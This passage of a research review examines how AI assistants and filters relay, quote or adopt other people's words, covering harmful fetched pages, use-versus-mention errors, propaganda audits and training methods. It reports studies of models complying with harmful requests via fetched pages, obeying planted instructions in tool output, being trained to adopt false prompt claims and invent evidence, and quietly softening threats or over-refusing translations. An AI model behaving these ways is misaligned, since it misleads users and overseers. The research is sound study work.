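In their tests, Chu and colleagues and Wuhrmann and colleagues put the harmful text in the prompt. OpenAI's exception covers text that a user supplies this way but not a page that the model fetches, so it would be useful to know whether models treat the two differently. To find out, researchers have to test the same text in the prompt and in a fetched page, with everything else unchanged.

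The closest test is in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, May 2026), which paired harmful requests with real web pages on the same subjects. In one condition the prompt contained the pasted page, and in another the model fetched a saved copy of it with a tool. An AI judge rated each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average for eight models was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with a pasted page and 2.66 with a fetched one.

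Including a page thus made a much larger difference than whether it was fetched or pasted. Fetching produced higher scores than pasting in five of the eight models, and the wording of the request also differed slightly between the two conditions. Nawal and colleagues think that a model becomes less likely to refuse once it has acted on a harmful request by fetching the page. In support of this, the average fell to 2.44 when the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards.

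The requests in this test were themselves harmful, unlike a request to translate or summarise, and the models did more than relay what they read. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25, and many of the harmful details in those replies came from the model, not the page. In Goffman's terms, the model was the author of those details, and a reader who saw them next to a link would wrongly attribute them to a website that had warned against the act.

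Syed and Yasaei (2026) also varied the channel in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, but they measured whether models obeyed planted instructions. They found that models mostly treated a tool's output as data.

No published test seems to compare how a model handles the same letter, like the one in the tenant's case, when it is pasted into the chat, attached as a file or found in the user's inbox. Such a test would ask each time for a translation, a summary or a quotation, and measure how often the model refused, left something out or dropped the attribution. Without one, nobody can say whether models follow OpenAI's stricter rule for fetched text. The results from Nawal and colleagues are weak evidence that they don't, since fetched pages led to more harmful replies on average. But none of the eight models they tested was made by OpenAI, and a model that helps too readily with a harmful request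 might still be cautious about summarising a threat.

The tenant could be hurt if her assistant treated text she pasted in differently from text in her inbox, whichever it relayed more faithfully. For example, if it translated threats faithfully when she pasted them in but left them out when it summarised her inbox, she would have good reason to trust it and might miss the neighbour's next message.

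### Refusing and failing to understand

In October 2026 the same group published a second test, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which varied the languages and let the model decide whether to fetch the page. The researchers paired each of 296 harmful requests with a link to a page that would directly help with it, and tested ten models in seven languages. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and, if it did, whether the answer was harmful. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. Translating only the page and leaving the request in English did not make the answers consistently more harmful.

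This test, too, used harmful requests, so its rates do not show how often models would relay a harmful page for an innocent user. Its more useful contribution is an audit of the answers that the scoring had labelled harmless. An AI judge sorted them into four groups:

- refusals, including those that offered a safe alternative
- answers that declined because of difficulties with the language
- answers that failed to do the task because they were generic, confused or incoherent
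- answers that turned out to be at least partly harmful

When the small models in the test (3 to 14 billion parameters) had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of their harmless answers were real refusals, while 51.5% blamed the language or failed at the task. In Igbo and Swahili, real refusals fell to 17.9%, and answers that blamed the language or failed at the task rose to 79.2%. Among the larger models, real refusals made up at least 70% of harmless answers in each of the four languages.

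A separate check supports the view that the small models often did not understand what they were reading. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to state in English what each request was trying to achieve. The small models succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In these four languages, their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7% and their rate of failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, while their refusal rate stayed at about a quarter. Measuring only harmfulness would therefore have made these models seem more careful in languages they barely understood.

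No person checked how the audit's AI judge sorted the answers, and a generic answer might be a deliberate way of withholding help. If generic answers are not counted as failures, the failure rate is still high, but it drops from 51.5% to 34.5% for Chinese and Hindi and from 79.2% to 62.5% for Igbo and Swahili.

Automatic tools can also mistake other replies for refusals. In *Translate, then Detect*, people checked replies that a detector had classed as refusals. The detector was right every time in the Thai and German samples, but only 40% of the time in the Arabic sample.

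The same uncertainty affects the 49% of translations that the Moderation API did not flag in the test by Chu and colleagues. All nine models had to write in Chinese, and four had only seven or eight billion parameters, so some translations that seemed cautious may just have been written in poor Chinese.

Suppose the neighbour's letter is in Igbo and the tenant translates it with a small model on her phone. If the model refuses, she knows she needs another translator. But if it produces a few vague sentences about a dispute between neighbours, she would not know that he had threatened her, and a test that looks only for harmful text would score the reply as safe.

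## How models and filters confuse quoting with asserting

If a tenant posts on the residents' web page and quotes a slur her neighbour used against her, an automatic filter may hide the post as hate speech because it mistakes a mention of the word for a use of it. When another resident asks an AI assistant about the same dispute, the assistant may state as fact that the tenant steals parcels, although this is only a reported claim by the neighbour.

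### Counterspeech that filters flag as harmful

Gligorić and colleagues tested models on counterspeech, posts that answer hateful or false claims, using 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies. In one pair, a post calls the Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply calls that claim inaccurate. Experts wrote the replies to hate, while social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation. On average, the longest phrase a reply shared with its statement was 3.4 words long, so a filter that only looks for certain phrases will often treat both texts alike.

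The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use in 20.0% of replies to hate and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. It rarely made the opposite mistake (4.4% and 3.9%). GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook far fewer mentions for uses, but it mistook half of the real misinformation for mentions.

They then asked the models to detect hate and misinformation directly. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, a widely used filter from Google, flagged 20.0% of the replies to hate as toxic, and an older fake-news detector flagged 97.9% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread as uses, but only 4.5% of those it had read correctly. This confusion therefore probably causes some of the false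 flags, although some replies may be hard to read in both tests.

Error rates also varied by topic. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jews, compared with 1.2% of those that defended women. Words such as "mRNA" and "vaccine" were common in the replies that models wrongly flagged, while "fake" and "lying" were common in those they let through. Errors were also more likely when a reply contained quotation marks, so people who mark words as someone else's are more likely to have their posts removed. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without, perhaps because people tend to quote word for word when the original is severe.

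Explaining the distinction to GPT-4 greatly reduced its false flags. The most successful prompt defined use and mention, stated that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With it, false flags fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The instruction or the examples alone had a smaller effect. GPT-4 still caught 77.6% of the real hate, down from 80.0%, and 89.6% of the real misinformation, down from 92.0%. The drop in false flags is worth this small loss in detection, but Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can disguise their own views as mentions. A filter that always excused quotation would give them a reason to do so.

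### Tests since 2024

Commercial filters make similar mistakes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, so they flagged too much counterspeech and missed hate expressed in coded language.

In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. Both sentences contain the same slur, and a filter gets credit for the pair only if it labels both correctly. On 72 such pairs, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. Yadav and Bhardwaj describe the errors as mislabelled counterspeech, but by their own count the classifier passed every sentence condemning a slur, and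 all its errors were abuse it missed. In a broader test that included misogyny without slurs, the best classifier did flag about a third of the condemnations.

The labels are open to question. The paper's main example of misogyny translates as "She was called [slur]", which reads more like a report than an insult. By the paper's standard, the tenant's post would count as abuse unless she added that the neighbour was wrong to say it. A leading language model gave the same label in every case, but it had been used to help write the test. It also marked two of the sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. Its perfect score shows at most what such a model can do under ideal conditions.

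Yadav and Bhardwaj also show that a test can easily make a filter look better than it is. In an existing set of 500 Hinglish comments, a rule that flagged every comment with a blanked-out word scored 100%, because only the misogynistic comments contained such blanks.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a related problem. The speaker is using the word, but not to degrade anyone. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general models and four moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs and had been judged by at least five people from the relevant community. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every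 reclaimed use, though its makers designed it to check chatbot conversations, not standalone posts. The annotators also had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a post alone may not show.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a Google filter, improved the most, but it did so by giving lower scores to both reclaimed and derogatory posts. It became more lenient without getting better at telling them apart. Other models repeated words from the definitions in their explanations, whichever label they gave.

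The most capable models of late 2026 can probably distinguish use from mention well in short, clear sentences. However, none of these tests shows this under fair conditions, and most of the systems they cover are older or smaller. Chance and Chang report that platforms are replacing Perspective, which its operators are retiring, with language models that follow a written policy. Whether the tenant's post stays online will therefore depend partly on which model the website uses.

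### News answers that adopt their sources' claims

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the largest study of the opposite error. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. They did not know which assistant had produced each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

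| Problem | Answers with a significant issue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | The page an answer cites does not contain the claim |
| Accuracy | 20% | An answer names a pope who has died |
| Missing context | 14% | An early forecast of an earthquake's death toll appears without explanation |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | A politician's praise of NATO appears as plain fact |
| Opinions added to a broadcaster's reporting | 6% of answers that referred to its content | An answer cites a broadcaster for the word "simplistic", which it never used |

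The 31% for sourcing covers missing links, broken links and irrelevant pages as well as lost attribution, and Gemini accounts for much of it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three averaged about 18%. The 6% for opinion presented as fact is a closer measure of how often an assistant adopts a source's claim, though it misses factual allegations such as theft. Of the answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant quotation errors, including invented quotes and real ones credited to the wrong person.

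In the NATO case, Copilot stated in its own voice that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, taken from an interview. Other answers attributed a claim to the broadcaster that had reported it. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London, and Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the site, he had not.

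The broadcasters' wording may have encouraged some of these errors. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use SVT sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini sometimes responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. The broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants treat their work, and the share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Still, the examples are specific enough for anyone to check against the sources.

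The BBC had run a smaller study about six months earlier. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. According to DW's web page on the project, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round appears to have followed by early December 2026. More recently, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of those unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

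That finding appears in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It reports on a harder test, in which the claims an assistant might relay are false from the start.

### Planted false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots with false claims that are spreading online. It asks about each claim neutrally, then as someone who assumes the claim is true, then as someone who wants to spread it. In one audit, described in Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, NewsGuard separated answers that stated a falsehood with authority from those that repeated it with a caveat, and grouped debunks and non-answers as "No Misinformation".

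Non-answers make the company's best-known result hard to interpret. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining answers were all debunks, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among only the questions that chatbots answered, the share repeating false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so part of the apparent decline in performance comes from chatbots answering more questions. Euronews (2025) notes that the French company Mistral had a rate of 37% in both years.

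*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 chatbots on 10 false pro-China claims. Excluding prompts from people who wanted to spread the claims, the audit found that the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The figures for individual chatbots are rough because each is based on only 20 answers per language. For example, Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin is a difference of three answers.

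One of the false claims was that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president. When asked about it in English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence. In Mandarin it replied, "Yes, according to multiple media reports", and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. The answer attributes the claim, but "multiple media reports" hides that the source is a government with a stake in the matter. The opening "Yes" also makes the claim the chatbot's own assertion, as it did in the overviews the Munich court considered.

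NewsGuard's next audit counted non-answers as failures, whereas the earlier scale would have scored them as harmless. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Someone comparing such audits needs to know how many answers repeated the claim, how many corrected it and how many did neither.

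In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. About three-quarters of the answers debunked the claim, which meant challenging it at the beginning, analysing it accurately and reaching the right conclusion. The chatbots left claims unchallenged less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context.

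A wrong attribution can be worse than none. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video imitating the magazine, so the answer credited a planted claim to a respectable source. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. ChatGPT handled the Taiwanese petition better by telling the user that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

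### A claim that changes owner twice

People increasingly give assistants texts that other assistants have written. Suppose a landlord's assistant summarises the minutes of a residents' meeting, and a property manager's assistant later condenses that summary for a monthly report.

| Text | Wording | Whose claim it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The neighbour claimed that the third-floor tenant takes parcels from the hallway. She denied it. | The neighbour's |
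| Summary | Residents discussed the parcels that the third-floor tenant takes from the hallway. | The summary's own |
| Summary of the summary | Residents reported that the third-floor tenant steals parcels. | The residents' |

The summary drops "The neighbour claimed" and so presents the thefts as a fact that the residents discussed. In the monthly report, several residents seem to accuse the tenant, which sounds more credible than an accusation from one hostile neighbour. The report also leaves out the tenant's denial.

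The property manager's assistant made only a small mistake. If residents discussed the thefts, it is natural to assume that some residents had reported them. Checking the report against the summary would therefore reveal little, and the manager would have to go back to the minutes to find out who had accused her.

Real answers contain similar chains. In its French answer to the question about Musk's salute, Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page for a claim about whom the gesture was meant to please. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The EBU could not tell from this whose view it originally was.

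Training can also strip a claim of its attribution before anyone asks the model a question. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* which found that almost a quarter of the content about Chinese political leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media. The study warns that this kind of influence "severs information and opinion from their source". A model that has learned a claim this way may have no source to cite when a user asks where the claim comes from.

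No published experiment seems to have measured how quickly attributions disappear when models summarise one another's summaries. A simple calculation shows why even a low rate could matter. If each rewriting drops an attribution with probability *d*, the chance that it survives *n* rewritings is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If each rewriting drops 6% of the remaining attributions (*d* = 6%), about 27% would be gone after five rewritings. This is only an illustration, because the 6% is the EBU's figure for the share of answers that present opinion as fact, not the share of attributions lost. The calculation also assumes that losses are independent and that no assistant goes back to the original text.

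### What someone believes and what is true

To relay the accusation properly, an assistant has to keep what the neighbour believes separate from what the tenant has done. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, tests this ability with 13,000 questions. In one task, a user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but when X was false, the models answered correctly only 54.4% of the time. They did better with other people's beliefs, at 80.7%. This is encouraging for relaying, since a relayed claim usually belongs to someone other than the user.

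Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person task with ten openly available models and 18 ways of stating a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. They were 50 points less accurate on false claims with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points more accurate with "I seriously doubt".

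The models' errors may come from fact-checking. In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true, although nobody had asked them to. On false claims, answers that followed such a check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the question. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% when the instruction forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37% when it required fact-checking. The models could therefore usually do the task when the instruction made clear which question to answer. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

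### Whether one fix would serve both

In many of these errors, a system responds to the embedded words and ignores the words around them. The filter flags a slur even though the sentence condemns it. Copilot kept Vondra's praise of NATO but dropped the attribution. A model that should report what someone believes instead checks whether the belief is true. Telling the model to first work out whose words or claims it is dealing with might therefore help with all three errors. The prompt used to teach GPT-4 about use and mention worked roughly this way.

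Other evidence also counts against a single fix. Definitions made some models worse at recognising reclaimed slurs. Telling a model not to check facts improves its reports of what people believe, but could be disastrous when the question is about a planted claim. Nguyen and Salim also warn that people could use such an instruction to suppress legitimate corrections. Some sourcing errors begin earlier, when an assistant searches badly or never opens the page it names, and asking whose claim it is will not help if the assistant has nothing to consult.

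The tasks also need different information once it is clear who said what. A filter has to judge how the tenant is using the slur she quotes, for example whether she is complaining about it or repeating it with approval. An assistant answering the landlord has to find out whether anything supports the accusation.

Overcorrecting in either direction creates new errors. A filter that treats every quoted slur as a mention will let through abuse in quotation marks, and an assistant that attributes every claim to a source will make settled facts sound doubtful. None of these studies measured both confusions in the same model, so it is unknown whether correcting one would reduce or worsen the other.

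## How to train and test the distinction

A developer who wants a model to avoid both confusions must first decide what the model should do with other people's words. The companies' rules, the court cases and the professional codes suggest a six-step procedure.

1. Identify whose words they are and who supplied them. If the source of a claim is missing, treat the claim as one of unknown origin.
2. Identify the operation. Quoting and translating reproduce a text, summarising and classifying condense it, and polishing, correcting and completing improve it. A reply or a sequel is new writing.
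3. Check for harms that attribution does not remove, such as usable instructions, private details, a new audience or a harmful purpose that the user has stated.
4. Relay the text faithfully, relay it with framing, relay part of it and say what is missing, or decline.
5. Add nothing harmful that the source did not contain.
6. Keep the attribution where a later reader will see it.

The second step matters most because a model often cannot verify who wrote a text, but the request nearly always shows what the user wants done with it.

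### Four hard cases

Suppose the landlord uploads ninety pages of residents' correspondence and asks which repairs are outstanding. On page 61, the neighbour threatens to hurt the tenant by the end of the month. The landlord did not ask about threats, but someone could get hurt if he misses this one. The assistant should list the repairs and add a sentence warning that page 61 contains a threat of violence against a tenant. He doesn't need the slurs or the accusation about the parcels to act on the threat. If the page contained only slurs, the assistant should not mention it.

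The model itself has to detect the harmful passage, because a separate filter may miss it. Chu and colleagues found that the detection rates of four safety filters fell by at least 25 percentage points when harmful text was part of a longer harmless document.

In another case, the property manager's assistant receives a message from the landlord's assistant saying that the third-floor tenant steals parcels and asking it to write her a warning letter. OpenAI gives tool results no authority, and messages from other agents often arrive as tool results. The request therefore has authority only if the manager has authorised such requests. The accusation has no known source, and a warning letter would restate it as fact. The assistant should ask the landlord's assistant for the source of the accusation and, if it gets none, tell the manager so. If the manager still wants to write to the tenant,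 the letter can ask what she knows about missing parcels.

A historian pastes in a twelve-page newsletter from a violent sect and asks for an English translation. Ten pages are sermons, and two explain how to produce a biological weapon. The assistant should translate the sermons and say that it left out two pages and why. The historian may be honest, but a model that translated those pages for her would also translate them for anyone who claimed to be a historian, and the possible harm is too severe to allow that.

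A man says a friend has received a threatening letter, pastes it in and asks the assistant to make it clearer. He may be helping the friend, or he may have written the letter himself. The assistant can explain what the letter means without knowing which is true, and that is all the friend needs. Only the sender would benefit from a more clearly worded threat. If the assistant will reproduce text that a user says someone else wrote, but won't improve it, users gain much less by lying about who wrote it, though a sender could still get his own threat translated.

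### Paired examples

A developer can teach the procedure by showing a model the same sentence in different roles. For example, "The third-floor tenant steals parcels" could appear in a letter that the user wants summarised, a post that rejects the claim, the user's own complaint and a court's finding. For each version, someone writes a correct reply and a wrong reply that differs as little as possible. The correct summary of the letter begins "The neighbour claims", and the wrong one leaves those words out. Training then makes the correct reply more probable than the wrong one.

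Parts of this method already exist. Gligorić and colleagues published pairs of harmful statements and replies, after checking by hand that each statement used the shared words and each reply mentioned them. They taught the distinction through a prompt rather than by training a model on the pairs. OpenAI says that most examples in its Model Spec include a compliant and a violating reply to a hard request near a decision boundary. No published study appears to have trained an assistant on the same sentence both asserted and quoted, so the effect of such training is unknown.

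*Translate, then Detect* reports the closest result, a drop in refusals after training on translation examples. But the researchers checked whether the retrained model had translated the posts, a weaker test than checking whether it had kept the insults at full strength.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from pairs. If every quoted threat in the training set comes from a user who mentions the police, the model may learn to look for the word "police". The examples should vary such details independently of the correct reply. For instance, only some quotations should have quotation marks, and some victims should just type "translate this" without explaining why they are asking.

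### Training on written rules

A second method teaches the model to reason from a written policy. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment and used it for its o1 and o3 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first stage works.

1. Take a request and attach the written policy for its category, with an instruction to consult the policy before answering.
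2. Have a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Have a second model, which also has the policy, discard examples with unsafe answers.
4. Remove the policy from the request, and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

The last step makes the model recall the relevant rule unprompted. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then rewards good answers to further requests.

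Outside OpenAI, researchers often use a strong model to produce the reasoning and train a weaker one on it, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) does. *STAR-1* (2025), which follows an open version of the method, matches 41,000 requests to policies written for eight safety categories, has a model reason through each request, and selects about a thousand examples for training.

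For relaying, the written policy could be the six-step procedure. Given the tenant's letter, the model might reason that the threat is the neighbour's, that the user wants a translation, and that a faithful translation adds no new threat. But these recipes sort requests by topic, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and relaying occurs in every topic. A developer would have to include the procedure in every policy. Otherwise, a model asked to translate a hateful letter might consider only the rule against hate.

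OpenAI acknowledges that deliberative alignment is not a complete solution. A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, it might apply the procedure correctly to a pasted letter but fail to apply it when the same letter arrives by email.

### Rewards that judge the output

Older safety training taught models to classify a request as acceptable or not, and then to comply fully or refuse. This approach is brittle. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 refused a suspiciously worded request for technical details about igniting fireworks material, but answered a differently worded request for the same information.

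Their alternative, safe completion, changes both stages of deliberative alignment. In the first stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the second, two graders read the request and the final answer. One scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. The other scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is

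*r* = *h* × *s*

An unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little even though it is safe.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completion and the other using refusal. People compared the models' answers to 2,000 real requests related to illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest ties. The safe-completion model also had more answers rated safe, 90% compared with 87%, and its share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. In automatic grading, it scored slightly lower for safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although its failures tended to be less severe.

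OpenAI used safe completion in GPT-5. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of this improvement.

Yuan and colleagues broke down their results by intent and topic, not by operation, so the results do not show how the method affects translation. The method could make translation worse if the safety grader penalises harmful words no matter who wrote them. The invented scores below illustrate this with three replies to the tenant's request for a translation.

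| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety, if the grader counts the neighbour's words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Softened translation, with no notice | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Open refusal, with advice | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

Training on these rewards would teach the model to soften threats without disclosing the change. OpenAI's graders are given the request as well as the answer, so a well-written policy could prevent this by having the safety grader count only harm that the reply adds. The faithful translation would then score 1.0. But the softened one would still score 0.9, since a grader that scores only usefulness may not detect what is missing.

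A third factor, fidelity (*f*), would fix this. If *f* is 0.3 for the softened translation and 1 for the other two replies, which misrepresent nothing, the rewards become 1.0 for the faithful translation, 0.40 for the refusal and 0.27 for the softened translation. That is the right order, because a tenant who receives a refusal at least knows she needs another translator.

Researchers have since also tried to make refusals more constructive. *AltSteer* (2026) changes only how the model words its reply, not which requests it refuses. This may help someone who asks for dangerous instructions, but the tenant would get a kinder refusal and still have no translation.

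### What models absorb from labelled text

Any of these methods may require training a model on harmful or false text labelled as such. The model may learn the text as fact despite the label.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true. The claims ranged in plausibility from a law of gravity that contradicts physics to a golfer's supposed refusal to join a new league. In one test, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified which parts were false. The notices weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents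 were false.

Slocum and colleagues found one reliable way to prevent this. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suspect the model learned the claim as part of a role, not as a fact. Labelling the conversations as false did not work for plausible claims.

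The accusation about the parcels is plausible, so a developer should not assume that the words "the neighbour falsely claims" will keep a model from learning it. It would be safer to invent the people in the training examples and to train the model to produce only the attributed reply, not the letter it responds to. After training, the developer can ask the model about the same people without showing it the letters. If the model says that one of them steals parcels, it has learned the accusation from the training.

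Training can also remove attribution that a model would otherwise provide. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this deliberately in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, to create models for safety tests that treat a claim in the prompt as their own knowledge. Before this training, a small version of Qwen3 almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false claim. They trained it on documents about thousands of such claims, with a prompt stating the claim before each document, then tested it on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that adopted the claim without naming the source rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after 10,000.

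The trained model also invented supporting evidence and dismissed the truth as outdated. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the claim without naming its source, reduced attribution again.

No developer would want this in an ordinary assistant, but a weaker version could arise by accident. If the people who rate replies prefer "She takes parcels from the hallway" to "The letter accuses her of taking parcels" because the first is shorter and sounds more confident, their ratings reward the model for dropping the attribution. Rewarding the model for keeping attribution might counteract this, but Sutradhar and Roger did not test that.

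Some researchers work on the distinction even earlier, in pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages so that the model learns to associate the two. Software can then steer the model away from text likely to contain the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also describes rewriting harmful passages to keep their factual content but present acting on it as risky or inappropriate.

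Rewriting is closer to what a good relayer does, since it adds framing and keeps the information. The marker depends on the program that decides which passages are unsafe. If that program mislabels a post condemning a slur as abuse, training with the marker will teach the model to avoid such condemnations as well as actual abuse.

### Existing tests of the companies' rules

Developers and researchers already measure how well models follow published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turns such rules into test cases and uses language models to score the replies. It tested 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

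OpenAI's suite is designed to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a few examples for each rule. This is a sensible way to find neglected rules, but a few examples cannot show whether a model treats a pasted letter differently from an emailed one. An average over all the rules would also hide the failures of a model that refuses too many translations and adds threats to the ones it completes.

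### A proposed evaluation

Nobody has run the following proposed test of relaying. It starts with 200 short texts by invented people, including threats, slurs, accusations, private details and propaganda. Some have gaps, such as a blurred verb or a missing flat number, which a model might fill by guessing. A public test should exclude working weapon instructions, which specialists can test separately under restricted access.

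The tester uses every text in every combination of three conditions:

- **Channel:** the user pastes the text, attaches it, or has the model fetch it from an inbox.
- **Operation:** the user asks for a quotation, a translation, a summary or a more polished version.
- **Framing:** the user adds no comment, criticises the text as someone else's, or presents it as their own view.

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations and 7,200 replies from each model. Before running the test, the tester writes down which responses the chosen rules allow for each combination. For example, refusing to polish a threat may be correct, but refusing to translate it for the person being threatened is usually an over-refusal.

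Each reply receives five separate scores.

| Measure | What the scorer checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model declined all or part of the task | It will not translate the letter |
| Fidelity | How many points on a checklist survive at their original strength | "I will hurt you" becomes "you will be sorry" |
| Kept attribution | Whether someone who sees only the reply can tell whose claim it is | "She steals parcels" |
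| Endorsement | Whether the reply adds agreement or approval | "The neighbour rightly points out" |
| Added harmful detail | Whether the reply contains anything harmful that the source lacks | The model fills the blurred verb with "kill" |

The checklist for the neighbour's letter would include the threat, its deadline, the slurs, the accusation and the order to tell nobody. For a summary, the tester would shorten the list to what the reader needs and accept a description of the slurs in place of the words themselves. To score attribution, people could read the reply without seeing the request, as the landlord does when he receives a forwarded summary, and answer "Who says that she steals parcels?"

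Attribution and endorsement need separate scores because a reply can attribute a claim to its source and still endorse it. For example, "The neighbour revealed that she steals parcels" attributes the claim to the neighbour, but "revealed" implies that it is true.

### Worked numbers

Suppose a model refuses 60 of the 200 requests in one cell, a rate of 30%. The usual estimate of the uncertainty, at 95% confidence, is

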